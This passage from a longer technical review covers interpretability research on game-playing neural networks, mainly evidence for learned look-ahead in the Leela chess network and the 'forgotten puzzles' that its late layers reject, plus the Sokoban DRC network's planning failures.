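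The DRC failed a level when it got 32 thinking steps, whereas thinking for too long did not hurt the maze network. The difference probably comes from training. The maze network had to give a good answer after a random number of repetitions, sometimes starting from a state it had already been working on. The DRC always had three ticks per move during training, so it never had to produce a good move after a long wait. Training the DRC with random pauses might make its plan more stable.

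More varied training can also make a network worse in some ways. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some loops. Even a very small number of loops sharply raised overall accuracy, but the new networks were worse at solving mazes larger than those in their training, and the researchers could no longer identify a method that matched their answers. Someone who retrained the DRC on more levels with competing boxes would have to check that it still handled long routes.

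Teaching a network a search method directly does not seem to solve the problem either. In *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* (2026), researchers trained recurrent convolutional networks to imitate the steps of standard search methods in mazes. The networks learned the steps, but their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections. Networks trained only on the final answer did better in every test of generalization.

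### Which failures are fair tests

Whether a failure counts against the DRC depends on the claim being tested. A 16×16 zig-zag level is irrelevant to the claim that the network solves levels like the ones it trained on, because it never trained on a board of that size and its output stage cannot accept one.

The zig-zag levels are a fair test of whether the network learned a general method for planning. The rules of Sokoban are the same in a long corridor as in a short one, and a standard search program would solve both, given enough time. The result partly supports the claim that the network learned such a method, because it needed only stronger signals to solve longer levels. It had learned how to extend a path, but with weights suited to short distances.

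The longer-route experiment starts from a state that the network might never reach by itself, so it is not a fair test of how well the network plays. The human-made levels are a fairer test, but not a completely fair one. Many are the right size, but people often design puzzles so that the obvious first push is a mistake, and randomly generated levels contain fewer such traps.

The level with two boxes and one target is the fairest test. It has the usual size and number of boxes, and the researchers did not edit the network's memory or replace its output stage. The network did not train on the medium set, which includes this level, but it solves most medium levels. This failure is also the hardest to attribute to limited range, because all the information the network needs is close by.

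But it is only one level, so it provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs. A better test would use a few hundred 10×10 levels in which two boxes are close to the same target and one of them has to go elsewhere, along with matching levels in which each box has its own target nearby. Researchers could run the network on both sets with and without thinking steps. If the extra steps eliminated the difference in solve rates between the sets, the network would mostly be acting before it had computed which box goes to which target. If the difference remained, the network would probably lack any reliable way to compute this.

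## Evidence for look-ahead inside the chess network, and the case against it

Unlike the DRC, Leela has no memory between moves, so any look-ahead has to happen in a single pass through its 15 layers. There is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but researchers disagree about how general this computation is and how much it contributes to Leela's strength.

### Choosing the puzzles

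To find look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues needed positions that pattern recognition would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

To filter the puzzles, they used a weak convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 of Leela's size. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

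- The weak network gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there is one clear line to look for inside Leela.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5%. (Cruz, who reused this set in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, gives stricter limits of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply.)

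The filter favored sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. In the original collection, the figure was 47%.

The paper says that the researchers did not tune the filter on their results. But in a post about the project, lead author Erik Jenner writes that the team started with ordinary tactical puzzles, found noisy and often small effects, and then decided to discard the puzzles that a weak network could solve. The results immediately became cleaner. Filtering this way is reasonable for finding a mechanism, but the effect sizes apply only to the selected puzzles and would probably be smaller on tactical puzzles in general.

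### Patching the squares of future moves

In the knight puzzle described earlier, the sacrifice on g6 works because Black's king is on h8. When Black's h-pawn takes the knight, it opens the h-file, and the rook can give checkmate from h4.

In the altered position, a piece on h6 stands between h4 and the king and blocks the rook's check. Jenner and colleagues chose this edit from a few hundred candidates. An edit had to cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10%. They also discarded edits that made the position much better for the player, for example by leaving the opponent's queen where White could capture it. From the rest, they chose the edit that least changed the move probabilities of the weak network described earlier.

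They then patched one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, h6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, h4 has the largest effect, and in the late layers g6 does, because the policy head scores the knight move partly from the activations there. The information therefore seems to pass from the altered square to the square of the future rook move, and then to the square of the immediate knight move.

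The researchers measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the correct move,

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where *p* is the probability Leela gives the move. Over all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they left out the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, and took the largest effect among all the others in each puzzle. The average was only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

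The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

### Cutting the link from the third move to the first

If the choice of the first move depends on information at the third move's square, some part of the network must carry that information back to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight is the one carrying information from the third move's square to the first move's square, which in the knight puzzle would be from h4 to g6.

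The researchers set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. This is a large effect for one number out of about 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so either the information reaches Leela's output by other routes or the correct move does not depend on it in those puzzles.

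The result also depends on sacrifices in which the opponent immediately captures the piece that just moved. In puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, most of the paper's effects are weaker but similar. For L12H12, however, the comparison reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the link. The head may have a different function in those positions.

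Another experiment tested whether Leela computes the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the legal moves of one kind of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers therefore cut the links leading from the third move's destination square in the heads for the matching piece, except the link to the piece's starting square, so that Leela could still represent the move itself.

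The test used puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did cutting links out of a random square, so general damage to the network does not explain the drop. The tested heads probably also do simpler work, such as tracking which squares a rook attacks now, and disrupting that work may account for some of the drop.

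### Reading the third move

The L12H12 link also suggested a design for a probe. Let h(y) be the activations at square *y*, and let t₁ be the square where the first move lands. The probe gives every square on the board the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)),

where *U* and *V* are matrices learned in training, and turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

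The probe mentioned earlier picked the right square 92% of the time on Leela and 15% of the time on a network with random weights. The 92% was measured after layer 12, on puzzles held back from training. A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The random network still passes on the board position in scrambled form, so the 15% indicates roughly how much the probe can compute by itself. The rest depends on something Leela learned. The 92% applies only to puzzles with one clear line that Leela solves confidently, and accuracy would have to be lower in positions with several reasonable continuations.

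Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of test on 23,601 puzzles selected by the same criteria and found the same patterns, with a probe accuracy of 90%. They also found look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails.

Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions but measured the drop in the value head's estimate of Leela's chance of winning instead of the probability of a move. The results were similar, as expected, since the value and policy heads share all 15 layers. Information about the third move therefore affects both which move Leela prefers and how it evaluates the position.

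### Up to seven moves ahead

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. For the seventh, Cruz collected 2,200 longer puzzles with a looser filter, which let the weak network give the first move a probability of up to 20%. Probe accuracy fell with each further move, and for the seventh it was only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square also had a small effect. Seven moves is therefore about the limit of what these methods can detect, and Leela does not reliably look ahead that far.

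The results also varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz labeled each puzzle by the squares where its moves land, giving every new square the next number. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. If Black had replied on some other square, the puzzle would be a 123.

L12H12 mattered most in type-112 puzzles. No single head stood out in type-123 puzzles or in type-122 puzzles, where the player's third move lands on the square of the opponent's reply. L12H12 carried more information back in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in lines that do not.

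The effect of patching the fifth move's square also depended on the puzzle type. It was strong in 11223 puzzles and almost absent in 11233 puzzles. In a 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square of the player's first move and again on the square of the third, and the fifth move lands on a new square. The last three moves therefore repeat the 112 pattern of the first three. In these puzzles, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. The head seems to respond to this kind of tactic wherever it occurs in the line, although a few puzzle types were exceptions.

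Cruz also found that probes could decode the opponent's moves with high accuracy, even though patching the squares involved had little effect. A network that follows a line of play needs some information about the opponent's replies. Leela has this information, but nobody has shown that the network uses it.

### Whether the network compares lines

All the tests so far examine a single line of play, so they can support look-ahead but not search. In his post, Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but the team had only anecdotal evidence for this. The post also describes an alternative in which Leela examines one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falls back on a move that generally looks safe.

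For comparison, Cruz tested Leela on 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Each move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move. The main line could not end in checkmate, and the player's four landing squares had to be different so that patching could separate the two lines.

Patching the first-move square of one line made Leela favor the other, which is unsurprising because the policy head reads those squares directly. Patching the third-move square of one line often had the same effect. This result is more informative because it shows that later moves in a line can influence the choice between two first moves.

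This still doesn't require Leela to compare the lines with each other. Suppose two moves each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching cuts the second move's weight to a third of its original value, the weights become 45, 15 and 10, and the first move's probability rises to 45/70, or 64%. It rises only because probabilities must add up to 100%, without Leela re-examining the first move.

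Scoring two lines separately and choosing the one with the higher score might still count as search under the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use for the Sokoban network, but only if the scores reflect where the lines lead. The test does not establish that they do. The evidence is also limited, because the groups that Cruz analyzed contained between 36 and 111 puzzles, and in at least half of all the puzzles Leela's preference was not in fact evenly split.

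A study of a newer and larger Leela network, BT4, also suggests that the computation for different moves is mostly separate. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation down into features, small units that often respond to something recognizable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of BT4's two favorite moves, they found the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. They then measured the overlap between the two sets *A* and *B* as

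overlap = features in both A and B / features in A or B.

The average overlap was 7.05%, so the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63%, or about three features. Removing a feature affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The overlap is evidence that BT4 assesses the candidate moves separately. But a network that judged each move only by how it looks on the current board would probably also use different features for each, because two moves usually involve different squares. To show that BT4 compares lines of play, researchers would also have to find that the separate features represent later moves.

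### The pattern-recognition objection

In the comments on Jenner's post, a critic argued that Leela may have learned multi-move patterns instead of look-ahead. In the knight puzzle, the pattern would be a king on h8, no escape on g8, and a rook that can reach the h-file. With more training, the network would add exceptions for positions where the sacrifice fails, such as when Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 or a knight on g2 that guards h4.

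A network like this also needs information about h4, because the pattern holds only if the rook can safely go there. Patching h4 would therefore hurt its performance, and a probe could learn that h4 is where the rook will land. According to the critic, the two kinds of network would differ in unfamiliar positions. If the bishop blocks the check in a way that no training game contained, only a network that follows the moves could detect the block.

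This is a serious objection to the patching and probing results, since both methods detect information without showing how the network computed it. The attention heads are harder to explain this way. Jenner replied that they seem to do the same job across many different positions, and that there is no sharp line between a pattern and an algorithm. A network might learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, also for their mirror image, or, more generally still, for any piece that lands on g6.

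Leela seems to fall somewhere in the middle of that scale. L12H12 handles the same kind of tactic at different depths, which a memorized pattern would not explain well. But it also depends on sacrifices and checkmates, which would be unexpected in a general method for following moves. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether Leela shows "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

The critic also proposed a test, which was to train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but with one tactical theme left out of the mate examples. A network that looks ahead could still find mates with that theme by playing out its own predicted moves. Jenner doubted that the result would be clear, because the two predictions share most of their computation and the network might generalize to a narrow theme anyway.

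### A test on composed problems

The critic later ran a rougher version of this test on the existing network. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, its value head should also predict a win.

The critic collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers usually design such problems so that the solutions are hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. Removing problems with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move left 1,895, all with White to move and win. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten turns.

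Leela's top-ranked first move was correct in slightly more than half of the problems, but even in those the network gave White only about a 40% chance of winning on average, however long the mate was. When the move was wrong, the average was about 30%. Even in the problems Leela solved, the estimate fell to about zero when White was far behind in material. A player who had found a forced mate would be almost certain of winning, regardless of material. In many of these problems, then, Leela seems to find the right move without detecting that it wins.

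The critic also expected longer mates to be harder for a network that looks ahead, but Leela solved them more often than shorter ones. This is weaker evidence because, as the critic points out, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves for the clever idea.

On mates taken from Lichess, Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend with BT4, which also played without external search.

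| Length of mate, in the player's turns | Solved by BT4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

Look-ahead with a limited range would produce this trend, but so would pattern recognition, because longer mates are harder to recognize as patterns. Also, if a solution has to include every move, a longer one offers more chances for a mistake. The effect of depth therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations in either set of puzzles.

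Jenner replied that the composed problems are so hard that Leela probably gets many first moves right by luck, because the move looks natural for some other reason. The original study used the weak network to try to exclude such cases. Jenner predicted that on the composed problems the weak network would give the correct move a fair probability, and that Leela would be less confident and often go wrong later in the line. The critic had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it selects the problems that networks are bad at.

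Jenner and the critic disagreed mainly about how firmly to state the conclusion. The critic held that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's success. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, but thought that one unusual set of problems was not enough to show this.

### Existence, importance and playing strength

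The debate mixes three claims with very different support. The best supported is that Leela looks ahead. Both interventions and probes support this, and a separate team has repeated the results. The pattern-recognition objection is mainly about the second claim, that the computation is general. It also counts against the third and stronger claim, that Leela plays through a line position by position, for which there is no direct evidence.

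The claim that look-ahead matters on the selected puzzles also has good support, especially for sacrifices. The filter passed 2.5% of puzzles, discarding those that a weak network can solve and those that Leela fails. Leela may look ahead in both kinds of discarded puzzle, so 2.5% is not necessarily the share in which it looks ahead.

There is little evidence that look-ahead explains Leela's general playing strength. Jenner writes that the look-ahead mechanisms were, anecdotally, "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game.

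The strength of Leela's individual layers provides some indirect evidence. Sandmann and colleagues read a move from the network after each layer, skipping the later layers, and had the resulting players compete. Ratings rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, then climbed to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The sharp rise begins in the layer where L12H12 carries information back to the first move, which is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the network's strength. However, many other computations may finish in the same layers, and the earlier layers may hold useful information in a form that the policy head cannot yet read.

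A more direct test would be to remove L12H12, have the network play full games, and compare the drop in its rating with the drop from removing other heads in the same layer. If the rating hardly changed but the success rate on sacrifice puzzles fell sharply, the mechanism would be specialized, with little effect on ordinary play. A large drop in rating would be harder to interpret, because the head may also have functions unrelated to look-ahead.

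## Correct chess moves that the network finds and then rejects

Most of the look-ahead experiments used puzzles that Leela solves. In some puzzles that it fails, an earlier layer ranks the correct move first, but later layers replace it with another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) first reported this pattern in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In their 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they call these positions "forgotten puzzles" and investigate the cause.

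### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head normally reads only the last layer's output. The logit lens applies it to an earlier layer's output instead, to show the move the network would choose if its computation stopped there. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020.

Leela's 15 layers have the numbers 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between squares, and the feed-forward part then processes each square separately. Both parts change a square's numbers *h* by the same rule:

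h(new) = normalize( 2.34 · h + update ).

Normalizing rescales the square's 768 numbers to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each by a learned factor. To read layer 13, Sandmann and colleagues set both updates in layer 14 to zero, kept the learned factors, and left out some constants that normalization would have added. Keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so the readings do not depend much on this choice.

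Some later versions of the lens train an extra conversion step for each layer to bring its reading closer to the final output. Sandmann and colleagues avoided these versions because the training would have penalized the disagreements they wanted to study.

In the tournament between these readings, described earlier, each pair of players met 400 times. The reading taken before the first layer had a rating of only 351, while the last layer alone raised the rating by 598 points, from 1,670 to 2,268. By the standard Elo formula, such a lead gives an expected score of

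1 / (1 + 10^(−598/400)) ≈ 0.97,

so the full network should take about 97% of the points against a copy of itself that stops one layer early. When the researchers let the same players loose on Lichess against other bots, the gap between these two was 600 to 684 points, depending on the speed of play.

Leela's ranking of the moves also changes late. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking in the first layers correlated negatively with the final one. The correlation stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. In GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers used for comparison, the correlation rose almost steadily. With so much reordering in Leela's last few layers, one might expect some correct moves to lose first place.

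### A forgotten mate in two

In the study's main example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next turn. Every other legal move loses. The table tracks the winning move, a losing capture and the retreat that Leela finally chooses.

| Reading | Queen takes on f1 | Queen takes on h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
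| After layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move already ranks first after one layer, which is too early for much look-ahead. The early layers may simply favor captures that give check, since the losing capture on h2 also gives check and gets about a quarter of the probability. Layer 12, in which L12H12 carries look-ahead information back to the square of the first move, separates the two moves. The last two layers then undo the result.

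Some of that information still reaches the output. When the researchers cut the link in L12H12, the final probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The value head gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing in this position. Leela chooses the retreat to c8, but when the network is run on the position after that move, the value head gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing. When it is run on the position after the capture on f1, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning.

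Other cases are less clear-cut. In one, the probability of a correct rook sacrifice is 88% after layer 10 but 12% in the output, behind two rook moves that would keep the game roughly even. In another, a queen sacrifice that forces mate finishes just behind the top move, at 36.0% to 36.1%. A third correct move, a pawn sacrifice, is under 1% after layer 12, rises to 42% after layer 13 and falls to 11% in the output. "Forgotten" therefore covers both solutions that most layers favor and solutions whose probability rises only briefly in the late layers.

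### The forgotten and the solved puzzles

To build a larger set, Sandmann and colleagues started from the same 900,000 Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues and again used a weak network to remove easy ones. They counted a puzzle as forgotten if the correct first move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% when that move was due. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones.

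The last condition removes puzzles that Leela would not continue correctly. It doesn't show that Leela found the continuation at the start, since the second move of a mate in two is far easier to find than the first.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles. In 97.0%, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela plays.

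| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Correct move's probability after layer 13, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Correct move's probability in the final output, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Value head's chance of a win before the move, mean | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value head's chance of a win after the correct move, mean | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The comparison behind the 97.0% gives the value head an advantage, because that head evaluates positions in which the move has already been played. In the puzzle position itself, neither the policy head nor the value head detects the win.

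Its estimate there agrees well with the moves that the policy head favors. If π(m) is the probability of move *m* and V(m) the value head's chance of a win after that move, the chance of a win before the move should be about

V = Σ π(m) · V(m), summed over all legal moves.

For the forgotten puzzles, this sum is 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 points, more than half of the sum, because it has an average probability of 16.9% and a 75.7% chance of winning. The value head seems to predict how the game will go if Leela plays as it usually would.

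This also weakens the argument from composed problems, where Leela often ranked the right move first but gave White only about a 40% chance of winning. The estimate can be low if the correct move has the highest probability but only a modest one, and losing moves share the rest. The argument still has some force, because a network that had worked out a forced mate should give the first move nearly all the probability.

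### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

Leela may not have looked ahead on the puzzles it failed. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

Patching the square of the player's second turn (the third move of the line) again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if this patch did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, about as often as in Jenner and colleagues' original test. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting that link did more damage than cutting all the head's other 4,095 links at once.

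On puzzles where Leela finds the correct first move and then rejects it, probes identified the destination of the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on them. The researchers had to give the probe the destination square of the correct first move, since Leela does not choose that move. The 79% accuracy therefore means that Leela has information about how the correct line continues, but not that it has settled on that line.

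To test whether look-ahead made the correct move rank first, which the results so far do not show, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%, and cutting only the strongest of those other links did so in 5.8%. Cutting the L12H12 link together with the matching link in a layer 13 head that partly does the same job raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

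These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can reach the first move's square by other routes. Still, for many puzzles, nobody has shown that the earlier layers found the move by looking ahead.

### Where the correct move loses its place

After layer 13, the network ranks the correct move first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles. The attention part of layer 14 raises this to 63.4%, and the feed-forward part, the last step before the policy head, lowers it to zero. The final figure is zero by definition, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the network's final output does not rank the correct move first.

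In nearly two thirds of the puzzles, the correct move still ranks first when the last step begins and loses first place during that step. In the remaining 36.6%, it had already lost first place earlier. The attention part of the last layer favors the correct move, so "the last layer rejects the move" is too coarse a description.

The feed-forward part of the last layer strongly influences the final ranking whether or not the position contains a sacrifice. The researchers measured the update that each layer's feed-forward part makes, and the last layer's is far larger than the others.

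### A preference for safe play

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers apply a learned preference for safe play, which helps in most games but hurts when the winning move looks risky.

They needed a way to measure such a preference, so they borrowed the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016 whose evaluation people wrote by hand. It gives separate scores, in hundredths of a pawn, for features such as the safety of a king or the threats against a side's pieces. For a feature *c*, let Δc(m) be the change in its score that move *m* causes. A layer's preference for the feature is

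preference = Σ π(m) · Δc(m), summed over all legal moves,

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's reading gives the move.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quiet move improves the score for threats against the player by 30 and a sacrifice worsens it by 50. If a layer gives the quiet move 40% and the sacrifice 60%, its preference is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 50 = −18. If a later layer changes the split to 90% and 10%, the preference becomes 22. A shift toward safer moves therefore raises the preference.

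The researchers measured this in 10,000 positions from games between computers. From about layer 11 on, the readings from Leela shifted toward protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. Leela loses correct moves in the same layers, but its playing strength also rises steeply there, so the timing alone is weak evidence about the cause.

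### Steering against the preference

To test the cause directly, Sandmann and colleagues changed Leela's activations to make it care less about safety. They first calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations of a layer would most increase the final preference for a feature, averaged over positions from ordinary games. If *v* is this direction, with length 1, the edit at every square is

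h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v.

A negative α reduces the preference. The best setting used the score for the opponent's threats, at layer 13, with α = −0.5. This is a substantial edit, since it shifts each square's activations by half their typical length.

They tested it on 10,000 general puzzles, of which Leela normally solves 88.6%. To avoid exaggerating the effect by trying many settings and reporting the best, they chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The solve rate on the held-out halves averaged 92.4%. When the procedure also chose the feature and the layer, the solve rate was 92.3%, and it picked a safety-related feature every time.

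At the best setting, Leela solved 519 general puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, a net rise of about four points. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate set that was not used to choose the setting. The general puzzles are the fairer test because they include puzzles that an edit can make Leela fail, whereas Leela already fails every forgotten puzzle without the edit.

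Edits in random directions did much worse, so the gain does not come from just disturbing the network. The "safety" features might still only be labels for kinds of move, in which case steering would simply make Leela play more captures and checks without regard to risk. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 Stockfish features separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that separate them better tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety features worked clearly better than this relation predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better than predicted.

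So the steering changes something related to risk, but it is less certain that steering removes the particular preference that makes the network fail forgotten puzzles. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the failed puzzles whose solution no layer had found, where there was no earlier solution to restore. A more aggressive network might just be better at puzzles, because people choose puzzles that have a forcing win.

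One result does point to the last layer. Steering toward attack as early as layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1% and recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual path until the late layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early edit weakened the late reversal more than it improved the solution in earlier layers.

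Testing the steered network in full games would further distinguish the two explanations. If its rating fell while its puzzle score rose, the preference would be useful in general and harmful mainly in positions like these.

### How many failures are forgotten puzzles

The steering results also allow an estimate of how many of Leela's failures on general puzzles fit this pattern. At the best setting, Leela solved 9,246 of the 10,000 puzzles, a net gain of 390 (519 − 129). Without steering, it had therefore solved 8,856 and failed 1,144.

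Let *f* be the number of failures that some earlier layer had solved. Steering recovered 62.4% of these and 34.4% of the rest, and the two groups together make up the 519 puzzles gained:

0.624 · f + 0.344 · (1,144 − f) = 519.

This gives f ≈ 448, or about 39% of all failures. Rounding in the percentages changes the answer by only a few puzzles.

The researchers report in an appendix that steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, which provides a loose check on the 39% estimate. That would be 54% of 448, somewhat below the 62.4% at layer 13, where steering also worked a little better overall. Only a much larger number would have contradicted the estimate, so the appendix figure is consistent with 39% but doesn't confirm it.

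In roughly three out of five failures, no layer found the solution. If Leela kept every solution that any layer finds, its solve rate on these puzzles would rise from 88.6% to about 93%. This increase is an upper limit on how much late reversals lower the solve rate here, because some of the earlier solutions were probably found by chance.

### What the training target was

Leela's policy head learned to match the results of tree search, not to solve puzzles. If the search had favored the safe moves, the policy head would have been copying it correctly, and the fault would lie in the training objective.

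Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every puzzle to compute the target the network would have been trained on. On forgotten puzzles, the target gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1% and ranked it first in 99.4% of them.

They then compared the target with Leela's readings by the loss used in training,

loss = −Σ target(m) · ln π(m),

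which is smaller when the probabilities are closer to the target.

| Average loss | After layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved puzzles | 1.026 | 0.523 |

On 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the reading after layer 13 is closer to the training target than the final output is, so the last layer makes the output worse by the measure used in training. This rules out the explanation that the network was trained to choose the safe move in these positions.

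Training may still have produced the preference. These exact positions most likely never came up in Leela's training games, and the network uses the same weights for every position. In the table, the last layer raises the loss on forgotten puzzles by 0.507 and lowers it on solved ones by 0.503. With these averages, the layer would reduce the overall loss as long as positions like the forgotten puzzles made up less than about half of the total. Training could therefore strengthen the preference even if every target in a forgotten puzzle opposed it.

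The test has a gap because the finished network guided these searches, whereas an earlier model produced Leela's training data. A weaker model might have missed some of the sacrifices, and its targets would then have favored them less. This probably matters in only a minority of cases because the correct move's lead is so large, but running the search with the earlier model would settle the question. During play, search also lets the finished engine solve nearly all the forgotten puzzles if it can examine enough positions.

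### Lucky hits and useful reversals

The definition of a forgotten puzzle is loose, because the correct move can appear in any of the 15 readings before the final one. Most solutions begin with a capture or a check, which the early layers seem to favor anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a position has five tempting moves and a reading picks one at random. Neighboring layers tend to agree, so the 15 readings might amount to only three independent guesses. At least one of them would be right with a probability of

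1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

So a correct move that ranks first only after layer 1 or 2 is hardly evidence that Leela solved the puzzle. The stronger cases are the 3,781 puzzles in which the correct move still ranks first after layer 13. Cutting the look-ahead links in layers 12 and 13 removed it from first place in 32.2% of these, compared with 8.4% when other links of similar strength were cut. The difference is direct evidence that in about 900 puzzles, or a tenth of the forgotten set, look-ahead put the correct move first and later computation removed it. The real number is probably higher, but the experiments do not establish that Leela found and then forgot the solution in all 8,648 puzzles.

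Leela still plays better overall when its move is read from the final layer than from layer 13. Reading it at layer 13 would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 that the full network solves, and it would lower Leela's rating in full games by almost 600 points. In the forgotten puzzles, the final layer fails to distinguish a sound sacrifice from the many unsound ones it correctly rejects.

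The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers and different widths, so the pattern is not an accident of one training run. But all their experiments on the cause used a single network. All of Leela's transformers normalize their activations in the same way, which is less common in recent language models. Sandmann and colleagues point to reports of language models that have a correct answer in their middle layers and later replace it, for example with one that agrees with the user. The resemblance is suggestive, but those studies involve different networks and different influences on the answer.

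Nobody yet knows how the last feed-forward part computes its preference. The Stockfish scores are a human-designed stand-in and evaluate only the position right after a move, so they may match Leela's own features poorly. Researchers could look for individual units in that part of the network that lower the score of sacrifices, then switch them off one at a time. If a few units accounted for most of the reversals, researchers could study what those units respond to and why a forced mate two moves away doesn't prevent the reversal.

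## What external search adds to the same kind of network

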